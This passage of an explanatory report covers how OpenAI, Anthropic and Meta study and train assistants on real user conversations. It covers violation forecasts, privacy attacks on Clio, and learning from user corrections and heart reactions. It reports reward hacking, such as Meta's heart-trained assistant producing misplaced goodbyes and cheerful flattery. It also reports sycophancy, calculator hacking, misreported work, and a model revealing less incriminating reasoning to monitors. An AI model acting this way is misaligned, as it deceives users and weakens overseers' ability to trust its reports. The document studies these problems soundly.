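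In its announcement, OpenAI calls the GPT‑5.4 forecasts "pre-registered", meaning that the researchers filed them before seeing the results. Williams and colleagues first filed forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before they looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts are still a fair test of the method, but they were not available when OpenAI decided to launch the model. The researchers also corrected two errors after seeing the outcomes, and both corrections made their method look worse.

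OpenAI now publishes some forecasts of policy violations when it launches a model. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicts from a simulation that about 8.6 of every 100,000 responses from GPT‑5.6 Sol would violate OpenAI's harassment policy. The simulation also suggested that prohibited sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. The forecast informed OpenAI's decision to release the model, but OpenAI still had to judge how much prohibited content was acceptable, and it considered this rate low enough.

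Published forecasts are most useful if someone checks them later. OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for the previous model, GPT‑5.5, because it had since changed the simulation too much. It says it will prioritize such checks in future.

### Why rare failures escape

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure with exactly that frequency would appear once on average in a sample of 200,000 messages, with a 37% chance of not appearing. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, but an assistant that held a billion conversations a month would produce it about 100 times a month.

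Recognizing a new kind of failure takes more than one example, so Williams and colleagues assume that their audit will detect any new kind that appears at least ten times. A failure must occur about once in 35,000 responses for them to be confident that it will appear that often among 700,000. OpenAI therefore continues to look for rare and severe harms through red-teaming, in which people or other models deliberately try to provoke failures.

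A larger sample would not help if the failure depends on something new. For example, if a model gains the ability to make purchases, old conversations will contain few requests to buy anything. The researchers warn that their results do not show how well the method would work after a sudden jump in a model's abilities.

### A public substitute for private logs

Outside researchers cannot replay ChatGPT's private logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered people free access to GPT‑3.5 and GPT‑4 in exchange for permission to publish the transcripts. Other researchers have searched the collection for training signals.

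Sheahan and Carroll had recent OpenAI models write new final answers to about 100,000 of these conversations, and compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT. In tests by Williams and colleagues, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private logs. Sheahan and Carroll, who included more models, found an average factor of roughly 3 for WildChat, with 95% of forecasts within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. If a failure occurs 10 times per 100,000, a forecast that is off by a factor of 11 would be either 110 or about 0.9.

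WildChat can therefore help outsiders distinguish common failures from rare ones, but it is much less useful for comparing similar models. When Williams and colleagues used it to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did reproduce calculator hacking in GPT‑5.1 at a rate similar to the real rate, even though the conversations were more than a year older than the model.

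The collection is weakest for the kinds of use that have changed most. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. The errors were much larger for failures involving tools and long tasks, such as misrepresenting completed work.

A public collection also allows comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT‑5.4 judge the answers of 15 models from four developers. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. The ranking's agreement with published results from Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic developed, is a better reason to trust it. The two put 53 of the 55 pairs among their 11 shared models in the same order.

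### What the categories and judges leave out

Designers still decide what counts as a failure in most of this work. They wrote the Model Spec and defined the categories used in the simulation. The audit can suggest new categories, but it covers only misaligned behaviour, not other kinds of poor answers. "Fabricated facts", for example, includes only claims that the model's reasoning indicates are untrue. If a model gave the wrong dose of a medicine and its reasoning did not indicate the error, the mistake would not count in that category.

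The sentiment search is more open-ended, since users can be annoyed by anything. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT ended eight consecutive messages by asking whether it should take the obvious next step, and the user eventually asked it to stop. Each question was harmless by itself, and the pattern was only a borderline violation of the Model Spec.

The judges make mistakes, and even a small error rate can distort the results when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 responses contain a certain failure, and the judge catches all of them but also wrongly flags one good response in 10,000. It will flag about 20 responses per 100,000, half of them false alarms. If the next model fails twice as often, the judge will flag about 30, so a doubling will look like a rise of 50%.

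Comparing the forecast with real conversations would not expose this problem, because the same judge labels both, and the forecast could match the later measurement perfectly while both were wrong. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT‑5.6 report that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. People would have to check a sample of the judge's decisions to find out how imprecise the labels are.

For some categories, the judge also looks for signs of dishonesty in the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT‑6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that reasoning. A lower count of fabricated facts in a future model could therefore mean that the model lies less or that it reveals less in its reasoning.

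Old conversations cannot show how people would react to the new answers. The replay stops after one response, so nobody runs the new macro and discovers that the data is gone. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns, which did not meaningfully improve their forecasts, but they were counting known kinds of misbehaviour. To find out whether users would have got what they needed, a developer has to observe real users or test the outcome directly.

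### Consent and privacy

For both methods, OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations only from users whose settings allow their data to be used to improve its models. The forecasts also exclude Temporary Chats, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with attached files, and use through other companies' software. They would therefore miss a fault that arises when ChatGPT reads an uploaded contract. If people with medical or legal worries are more likely to withhold permission, the logs will also underrepresent the conversations in which mistakes do the most harm.

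Even when a company has permission to use a conversation, showing it to others may expose private information. OpenAI automatically removes account identifiers and other identifying details before the analysis and publishes only overall rates. Clio, which also excludes business customers, prompts its models to omit private details, discards small groups of conversations and checks the final summaries. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the summaries when they audited a run over 5,000 conversations, but they offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy.

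Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that such protections can fail. They attacked a local copy of Clio that contained invented medical conversations. Knowing only a patient's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the patient's illness in up to 65% of cases. They did not attack Anthropic's live system or expose any real user.

The risk matters more as access widens. In August 2026, Anthropic presented a pilot in which outside researchers study Claude's usage through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, and published summaries from the pilot. Anthropic reported that an outside audit had failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider outsiders who add their own conversations to influence the summaries. Anthropic has acknowledged the risk of such attacks and is exploring better filtering and tighter access.

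## Corrections users make in conversation as training data

OpenAI uses changes in a user's mood to find failures, but not as training data. Several research groups have tried to train models on users' replies to the assistant. A user who replies "No, I meant 2019" shows that the answer was wrong and how to fix it, at no cost to the developer.

Most of this research uses two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M (LMSYS). People in WildChat mostly brought everyday tasks. LMSYS holds about a million conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people mainly wanted to test the models.

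### How a model finds the feedback

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, defined five kinds of feedback:

- repeating or rephrasing the request
- pointing out an error and correcting it ("No, I wanted...")
- pointing out an error without correcting it ("That's incorrect")
- asking for clarification ("Are you sure?")
- praise or thanks

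One of the researchers read 223 LMSYS conversations and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of them. Only nine were praise. The team then gave a language model the definitions and asked it to quote any feedback it found. It marked 134 passages in the same conversations, and 58 matched the researcher's. Many of the other 76 were debatable. For example, one user asked how the model worked and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?", which could be a request for clarification or a new question.

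When the researchers left out the definitions and asked only for passages that revealed how satisfied the user was, the model returned 693, and none matched. With the definitions, it extracted 173,859 pieces of feedback from the whole collection, about 15 negative for each positive one.

Finding feedback in long conversations is still hard. Liu and colleagues labelled every follow-up message in 109 conversations and gave the detector a better prompt with worked examples. Even then, the detector found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback.

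Estimates of how common feedback is depend on the definition. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) classed 17% of follow-up messages in a WildChat sample as negative, 1% as positive and the rest as neutral. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counted about 36% of WildChat follow-ups as new attempts that contained feedback. Its examples include a user who asked what wearing a hood meant in a fictional world and then how that world's social classes saw the custom, though many readers would call the second message a new question.

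### Which feedback to act on

Praise is rare, and some of it rewards bad behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. They read examples and saw users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to get the model to break its safety rules.

Complaints can mislead in the same way, because users also object when a model rightly refuses. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on 186,000 WildChat responses, which they labelled according to the user's reaction. They found 572 complaints about justified refusals, 0.3% of the data, and corrected those labels. In test cases that called for a refusal, their smaller reward model preferred a proper one 28.5% of the time without the corrections and 90.4% with them. But on harmless requests, the share of cases in which it preferred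 the helpful answer fell from 97% to 72%, and users' reactions could not determine how to balance the two.

A complaint can also be fair but apply only to the person who made it, as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge whether acting on each complaint would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. A complaint about a missing ingredient would pass this test, but the request for a vegan dish would not. A human annotator reviewed 165 of the model's decisions, judged 86% correct and 7% incorrect, and lacked the expertise to assess the rest.

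Wishes that fail the test can still be useful to an assistant that remembers them for the user who expressed them.

### Gains on short questions, losses on long ones

Liu and colleagues tested whether it helps to train on the content of a complaint, instead of only on the fact that someone complained. They took messages whose first answer had drawn a complaint and had a stronger model, GPT‑4o-mini, rewrite the answer to address the complaint. For comparison, they had GPT‑4o-mini answer the same messages from scratch without seeing the complaint, and answer randomly chosen messages. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate one set of answers at a time, with 20,000 conversations per set.

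GPT‑4 graded the results on two tests. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written for the test. WildBench has harder requests from real users, which are more than five times as long on average. The table gives the scores after training on WildChat.

| Answers used in training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
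| Fresh answers to random messages | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Fresh answers where users had complained | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers rewritten to deal with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on the rewritten answers gave both models their best scores on MT-Bench. On WildBench, it worked less well than training on fresh answers to random messages, and Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. With LMSYS data, the rewritten answers worked better than the fresh answers on MT-Bench for Vicuna but not for Mistral, and worse on WildBench for both models.

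Liu and colleagues suggest that such training may help with easy tasks but not hard ones, or that it teaches the model to guess at unstated wishes when it should follow clear instructions. The pasta example supports the second explanation, since a model trained on it would learn to add a condition that most people do not want. The researchers did not remove such personal wishes. Guessing may help when a question is short and vague, but a user who writes several hundred words has usually said what they want.

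A reward model also compared the rewritten answers with the fresh ones. On WildChat, it scored the rewritten answer higher 44% of the time when it was given the complaint, and 9% of the time when it was given only the original request. The 9% figure is partly justified, because the request "pasta recipe" alone gives no reason to prefer a vegan one.

### Corrections that an LLM judge overlooks

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argued in September 2026 that user feedback is more useful than these comparisons suggest, because the models doing the grading are biased against it. To test this, they took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 hard questions, mostly on code and mathematics, and had Gemini 3 Flash write four faulty versions of each. One version reversed cause and effect, one removed a crucial detail, one swapped a name or number for a wrong one, and one inverted a piece of logic. For example,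 a database command that deletes inactive users will delete all users if the condition is removed. Annotators checked 64 of the 2,000 altered answers and confirmed that 92% of those were now wrong.

Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a short reply that a user might send, such as "You put < instead of >". A model then revised each faulty answer twice, once with this reply and once without. The researchers ran the test with a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B. They repeated it on 1,000 real complaints from public chat collections, after filtering out personal wishes.

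One LLM judge read the feedback and decided whether each revision had dealt with it. In a second comparison, a judge saw the two revisions without the feedback and had to say which was better. The last column of the table covers only cases in which the revision made with feedback had fixed the fault and the other had not, so the judge should always have preferred the one made with feedback.

| Data | Model revising | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fix |
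|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Large | 86% | 96% | 55% of 205 cases |
| Planted errors | Small | 49% | 81% | 81% of 574 cases |
| Real complaints | Large | 70% | 89% | 34% of 215 cases |
| Real complaints | Small | 26% | 53% | 54% of 274 cases |

Even telling the models only that their answers were wrong raised the share of planted errors they fixed, by about 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one.

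When the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared an original answer with its corrupted copy, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. This comparison was easier because the two answers were identical except for the planted error, whereas two revisions also differ in wording and layout. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style and fewer of substance, and the judge often chose the more polished answer even though it still contained the error.

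LLM judges also tend to miss faults they could not have fixed themselves. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of revisions by the small model. It chose the corrected answer in 88% of cases where it had been able to fix the same error without help, but in 72% of cases where it had needed feedback. A developer who uses an LLM judge to decide which user corrections to keep could therefore discard the ones that add most to what the model can already do.

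### How far to trust the count of fixes

One objection is that the test's design favours feedback. The judge that counts fixes and the model that writes the revision both read the user's complaint, so any answer that does what the user asked will tend to pass. This is no problem with planted errors, because the complaint describes a real fault. In a real conversation, the user may be mistaken, or may write only "that's wrong", which gives the judge nothing to check. Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that their count of real fixes is an approximation.

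Their comparison with human annotators supports the objection. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Kappa was 0.81 for planted errors and 0.24 for real complaints. Suppose the judge and the human each call 80% of revisions fixed. They would then agree on 68% of cases by chance. A kappa of 0.81 would mean they agreed on 94%, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed on 76%.

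This weakens the figures of 34% and 54%, because the same judge selected the cases behind them. If 40 of every 100 selected cases were mislabelled, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rightly chose the other answer in all of those, its 34 correct choices would come from 60 genuine cases, a success rate of 57%. That is close to the 55% for planted errors. The bias is therefore probably real, but the planted errors are better evidence of its size. Human raters could not easily resolve this, since the researchers found comparing two long, technical answers too difficult for their annotators.

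The bias also does not fully explain Liu and colleagues' results. GPT‑4 graded both of their tests with the same instructions, and gave models trained on the rewritten answers higher marks on one and lower marks on the other. A judge that always undervalued such answers would have given them lower marks on both, although GPT‑4 may be easier to mislead on harder questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models, so they have not shown that better grading would turn the losses on WildBench into gains.

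### Training on each user's preferences

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, had a language model summarize each WildChat user's preferences in up to five points, and included this summary in training. If the summary mentions a vegan diet, the model being trained can learn to offer vegan recipes only to people whose summaries mention one.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, in two ways. In the first, the model rewrote an answer to address the user's complaint, and training made the rewrite more likely and the original less likely. In the second, which needs no complaint, the model wrote 64 answers to a message. A reward model scored them against the summary of the user's preferences, and training favoured the highest-scoring answer over the lowest.

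OpenAI's o3 then compared the models' answers on new conversations with ChatGPT's original answers, taking each user's summary into account. Untrained Llama won 32.5% of the comparisons, and Llama trained on rewritten answers won 52.0%. But a version trained on answers that Llama had rewritten without seeing the complaints won 46.3%, so the complaints accounted for about 6 of the 19.5 points gained.

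Ten participants judged 50 answers each and also preferred the two trained models to untrained Llama, choosing them 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. The participants did not compare these models with the version trained without complaints, so this result does not show how much the users' feedback contributed.

Filtering had a much larger effect. The researchers discarded a rewritten answer if a reward model scored it below the original, and applied further quality checks. Without these filters, training on complaints raised the win rate by only 2.5 points, instead of about 23. In practice, which users' corrections were used depended on an existing reward model. This protects against bad advice from users, but it may also remove good corrections that the reward model fails to recognise, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

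Jin and colleagues also tried the first method on mathematics, for which no suitable collection of real conversations existed. They took 10,000 faulty solutions in which human annotators had marked the errors, and simulated a user who pointed to the first wrong step without correcting it. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Real users often wouldn't be able to find the wrong step.

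### Scoring an answer in hindsight

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses neither the categories nor the rewritten answers. Its method relies on the fact that a model can often identify what was wrong with its answer when given the user's next message. In the paper's example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only."

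The method calculates how likely the model was to write each token of its answer, first without the objection and then with it. The score for token *i* is

$$A_i = \ln \frac{P(\text{token } i \text{, given the conversation and the next message})}{P(\text{token } i \text{, given the conversation})}$$

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the answer. Suppose the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.5 and the objection reduces it to 0.05. The comma's score is ln(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, so training makes the model less likely to write it. The word "YES" stays about as likely as before, so its score is near zero. If the user had changed the subject instead of objecting, the probabilities would hardly change and the model would learn almost nothing.

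The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations chosen because they contained feedback. Its score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. Its score also rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which GPT‑4 Turbo judges, and from 14.0% to 15.5% on a set of hard mathematics and coding questions. Training on 14,000 random conversations instead produced smaller gains on the first two tests and lowered the score on the hard questions to 13.4%. With the selected data, the smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but still lost 1.2 on the hard questions.

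The gains are modest, but they came without human ratings or a separate reward model. However, the method does not solve the pasta problem. A request for a vegan version would make the word "bacon" less likely in hindsight, and training would then discourage bacon for everyone.

For a single user, this is an advantage. Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated a person who liked short, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, the adapted model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons, and when the simulated user's taste reversed, the model adapted again. The same language model simulated the user and judged the results, so real people might be harder to please. The researchers also warn that the method cannot distinguish honest feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

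### When users cannot see the mistake

All these methods depend on users noticing that something is wrong. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when they can't, using small models that trained every night on attempts that had apparently pleased simulated users. In one set of customer-service tasks, the customer could see the conversation but not the database the agent was supposed to update. A separate model read the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

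In a shopping task, the simulated users knew whether they had received the right product, but some politely thanked the agent even when it had failed. An early version of the model that interpreted their reactions counted this thanks as success, and three of the five agents that relied on it collapsed. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five agents that relied on this version performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true outcomes, but they then slowly declined because clear verdicts were scarce. Across 97 two-week runs, agents generally ended up worse when a larger share of the attempts they had learned from were failures. For tasks like changing a booking, a developer can avoid much of this risk by checking the database before treating a customer's thanks as evidence of success.

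## Meta AI: training a model to earn heart reactions

Learning from corrections requires users who notice a mistake and write back about it. Meta tried a signal that takes users much less effort. People chatting with Meta AI can hold a finger on a message and give it a heart. Han and colleagues trained versions of the assistant to earn more hearts.

They started from the objection that annotators' ratings may not reflect what everyday users want. Someone who wants company late at night may care about things that an annotator comparing two answers at work would overlook.

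The objection does not show that hearts are a better guide. Han and colleagues call them a practical proxy and do not claim to optimise satisfaction itself.

### Why they chose hearts

The researchers wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, but Meta AI has enough traffic that hearts are still plentiful.

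To test whether feedback was linked to long-term satisfaction, the researchers compared how often new users gave each kind of feedback on their first day with whether they were active 8 to 14 days later. They controlled for factors such as how many prompts each person had sent. When the share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of returning were 1.08 times as high. The figure was 1.05 for thumbs-up and 0.93 for thumbs-down.

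Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 30% of new users return, the odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.08 gives 0.46, which means 31.6% return.

Ten percentage points is a huge difference for a signal that averages 0.1%, and Meta's most successful version raised that average only to about 0.128%. Even if hearts caused people to return, the same odds ratio implies that this increase would bring back only four or five more of every 100,000 new users. Hearts may not cause anyone to return, because people who like the assistant on the first day are likely both to give hearts and to come back. The analysis is fair evidence that people who give hearts tend to like the product, but it gives little reason to expect that earning more hearts would keep more users.

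### Predicting a heart

The researchers trained a reward model, built on the small model Llama 3 8B, to estimate the probability that a message would receive a heart. Each example contained the message, up to ten turns of the preceding conversation, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. Training reduced the average binary cross-entropy loss, which for one example is

$$L = -\left[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

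Here *y* is the label and *p* is the predicted probability of a heart. For a message that received a heart, the loss is 0.22 if the reward model predicted a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 if it predicted 0.1.

A random million messages would include only about 1,000 hearts, and a reward model could achieve a low loss by predicting almost zero every time. The researchers therefore assembled a million examples, 10% of them with hearts. This inflated the predicted probabilities: the average for the untreated assistant was 2.2%, about 22 times the real rate. The inflation matters little for training because training depends on which response scores higher.

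The researchers tested the reward model on 5,000 later conversations. Given one message with a heart and one without, it would score the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. But hearts cluster in certain conversations, such as those where people bond with the assistant or ask for help with personal writing. A reward model could do well on this test by recognising warm conversations, even if it couldn't predict which reply would please the user most.

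Han and colleagues were aware of a related problem, that users give hearts to single answers rather than choosing between two answers to the same prompt. In an experiment, they took a public set of answer pairs that annotators had compared, kept one answer from each pair at random, and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at choosing between two answers than one trained on the pairs.

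The experiment leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is that the topic of a conversation with Meta AI is a strong clue to its label. The researchers picked answers at random, so every prompt was equally likely to come with a good or a bad label, and the topic did not help predict which.

The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so the team expected it to improve only tone and style. It sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give refusals a heart. Filtering the training data helped only slightly, so the researchers left most of the data unfiltered and relied on a separate safety score.

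### Adding hearts to helpfulness and safety

The researchers started with Llama 3 70B and used three reward models, one each for hearts, helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness and safety models learned from annotators' judgements. For each prompt, the assistant wrote four responses, a reward model picked the best, and the update made that response more likely. A penalty limited how far the assistant drifted from the original model.

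Each reward model had its own set of prompts. The method adapts a framework that Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, developed at Meta. They warn against scoring every response with the same mixture of goals. A mixture of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may suit ordinary questions, but it could favour a risky answer to a dangerous request. In their framework, each set of prompts produces its own update, and the weights apply when the updates are added together:

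$$\text{total update} = 0.7\,g_{\text{helpfulness}} + 0.3\,g_{\text{safety}} + w\,g_{\text{hearts}}$$

Each *g* is the change to the model computed from one set of prompts. Han and colleagues trained a baseline version with *w* = 0, a "moderate" version with *w* = 0.1 and an "aggressive" version with *w* = 0.3. Even in the aggressive version, the scores learned from annotators made up 1.0 of the total weight of 1.3.

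A drawback of this design was that, on the prompts used for hearts, it ranked the four responses by predicted hearts alone. If one response answered the question and another offered an affectionate goodbye, the helpfulness score did not affect which one ranked higher. It could counteract this only through updates from different prompts.

### What changed in the live test

Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each. The researchers also measured helpfulness and safety on fixed sets of prompts.

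| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per message, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The researchers describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because only the differences between Bradley–Terry scores matter. Adding 10 to every score would turn the 16% drop into a drop of about 2%.

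The Bradley–Terry formula converts these score gaps into preference rates. A gap of 0.07 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the moderate version's about 52% of the time. For the aggressive version, the gap is 0.25, and they would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. These rates are approximate because they are based on average scores, but they suggest a negligible loss for the moderate version and a noticeable one for the aggressive version.

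Unsafe responses rose by about an eighth in both. The version that gained 28% more hearts lost some helpfulness and safety, so the claim in the paper's introduction that hearts rose by up to 28% while helpfulness and safety held steady is too generous.

Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship, where users already gave them most often. One of the paper's examples shows the change in style. A user says that their day is going badly, and the baseline replies with sympathy and the question "What's on your mind?" The response with the higher predicted score drops that question, adds that tough times are temporary, and lists places to seek support. Some users would prefer the reassurance, but others would want to talk.

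### How the goodbyes arose

Users often give a heart as they leave a pleasant conversation, and the assistant's last message is often a goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The reward model learned to give farewells high scores, and the assistant learned to produce them even when the user wasn't leaving. One user of the aggressive version typed gibberish several times and got a farewell each time.

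The researchers saw this kind of repetition only in the aggressive version and recorded no visible reward hacking in the moderate one. But the two versions differed in degree, since the moderate one also used "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline, and both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions.

The goodbyes probably account for little of the rise in hearts. If a message with "bye" is twice as likely to receive a heart, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by about 2%, but they rose by 28%. Han and colleagues suspect that a warmer tone caused most of the increase. Responses became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed.

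Shorter conversations could also have contributed, because Meta measured hearts per message and people tend to give hearts at the end. Suppose 100,000 conversations of ten messages each produce 1,000 hearts, a rate of 0.1%. If the assistant wraps up after eight messages and users still give 1,000 hearts, the rate rises by 25%, to 0.125%. The published results do not include hearts per user or per conversation, which would show how much of the gain came from shorter conversations.

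### Is the 9.7% increase statistically significant?

For their significance test, the researchers took a million prompts per version and a baseline rate of 0.1%. That makes 1,000 hearts for the baseline and 1,097 for the moderate version. The test divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error:

$$z = \frac{0.001097 - 0.001}{\sqrt{0.00105 \times 0.99895 \times \frac{2}{1{,}000{,}000}}} \approx 2.12$$

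If the versions were equally good at earning hearts, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 3.4% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from an increase of 0.7% to an increase of 18.7%.

The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned users, not prompts, to the versions, and one user can send many prompts. Some people give hearts freely and most give none, so ten messages to one person provide less information than ten messages to ten people.

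Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, explain how to allow for this. In the simplest case, where every user receives *m* messages, the variance is larger than the independent calculation implies by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *ρ* measures how alike one user's reactions are. It is 0 if knowing one reaction tells you nothing about the user's others, and 1 if each user always reacts in the same way.

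The moderate version's result would no longer be statistically significant if the variance were 17% larger. With ten messages per user, a *ρ* of 0.02 would increase the variance by that much. Suppose 1% of users give hearts to 10% of their messages and everyone else gives none. The average rate is still 0.1%, but *ρ* is about 0.10 and the variance is 1.9 times as large. *z* then falls to 1.54, and the probability of such a gap arising by chance rises to 12%.

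Real users also differ in how many messages they send, which can make the underestimate worse. In a simulation by Deng and colleagues where the number of observations varied between users, assuming independence gave a standard error of 0.0052, when the true figure was 0.0090. Meta could avoid the problem by calculating the variance from each user's total hearts and messages.

The evidence for the 28% increase is much stronger. Its *z* is 5.9, and the same correction would reduce it only to 4.3. Because a larger weight on hearts produced a clear increase, the moderate version's smaller weight probably produced some increase too, but the size of that increase is very uncertain.

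### How far to trust the predicted hearts

The researchers also wanted to use the reward model to check new versions of Meta AI before release. They calculated the average predicted score for each of ten earlier versions on the same 10,000 prompts and compared the scores with the changes in hearts that Meta had seen in live tests. The correlation was 0.95.

Ten versions is a small sample. If the versions are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. Even a correlation of 0.80 would be useful for spotting a version that users will like less.

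A more serious limitation is that none of the ten was trained directly to earn hearts. This matters because a proxy can track the real goal well in ordinary behaviour but stop tracking it once a system is trained to maximise the proxy (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024, *Correlated Proxies*). In one of the paper's traffic simulations, higher average speeds went with shorter commutes when cars drove as people usually do. When the researchers trained self-driving cars to maximise average speed, commutes became longer than before.

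Meta's reward model passed a first test of this kind, since it could still predict hearts after the assistant had trained on its scores. The average score it gave rose by 18% for the moderate version of the assistant and 33% for the aggressive one, while actual hearts rose by 10% and 28%. Both predictions were too high, but within the live test's margin of error.

The weaker link was between hearts and a good conversation. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as training on a correlated proxy that leaves the system worse at the real goal than before. Both heart-trained versions meet that definition if the real goal is what annotators call helpful, because both scored below the baseline, but neither does if the goal is whatever earns a heart. Han and colleagues had questioned whether annotators represent users, yet they needed a standard other than hearts to recognise the goodbyes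 as a fault.

Another Meta team predicted a gain that did not appear in a live test. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. On prompts from users, a reward model rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, a higher win rate than any successful version had. In the live test, one measure of engagement hardly changed and another fell by 2.9%. The team now treats an unusually high predicted win rate as a warning and tries to keep the rate below 65%.

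### Choosing where to stop

Users supplied the hearts, but designers chose hearts over thumbs as the training signal, decided which conversations to train on and set the weights. They also had to work out what they had trained the model to do. Developers who train on annotators' ratings can read the guidelines to see what the ratings should reward. Hearts come with no guidelines, so the researchers ran a sentiment classifier and read responses themselves. They acknowledge that this approach does not scale and can miss subtler changes.

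Han and colleagues judged that the moderate version struck a healthy balance. Going from baseline to moderate gained about 1.4 percentage points of hearts for each 0.01 lost in helpfulness, and going from moderate to aggressive gained about 1.0. Given the uncertainty in the 9.7% figure, the two rates could easily be the same, so the trade-off alone didn't show where to stop. They say that the goodbyes and similar "friendliness hacks", which they found by reading conversations, set a hard limit on how far they went.

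For future work, they suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high. A goodbye to a user who has just said hello should then get no reward, while a goodbye to a user who is leaving could still score well. This would probably stop the most obviously misplaced goodbyes, but it would not settle how warm the assistant should be, because many cheerful responses are also helpful.

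Nie and colleagues were more cautious about users' reactions. They tested a model that predicted hearts but did not use it in their final method. They judged such models unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, for several reasons:

- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The team compares this with the sycophancy that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.
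- They often skip a clarifying question and react to the final answer, so the reward model favours long answers over asking what the user meant.
- Reactions are more positive in some kinds of conversation than in others, so a reward model can score well by recognising the kind of conversation.
- The reward model pays too much attention to the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

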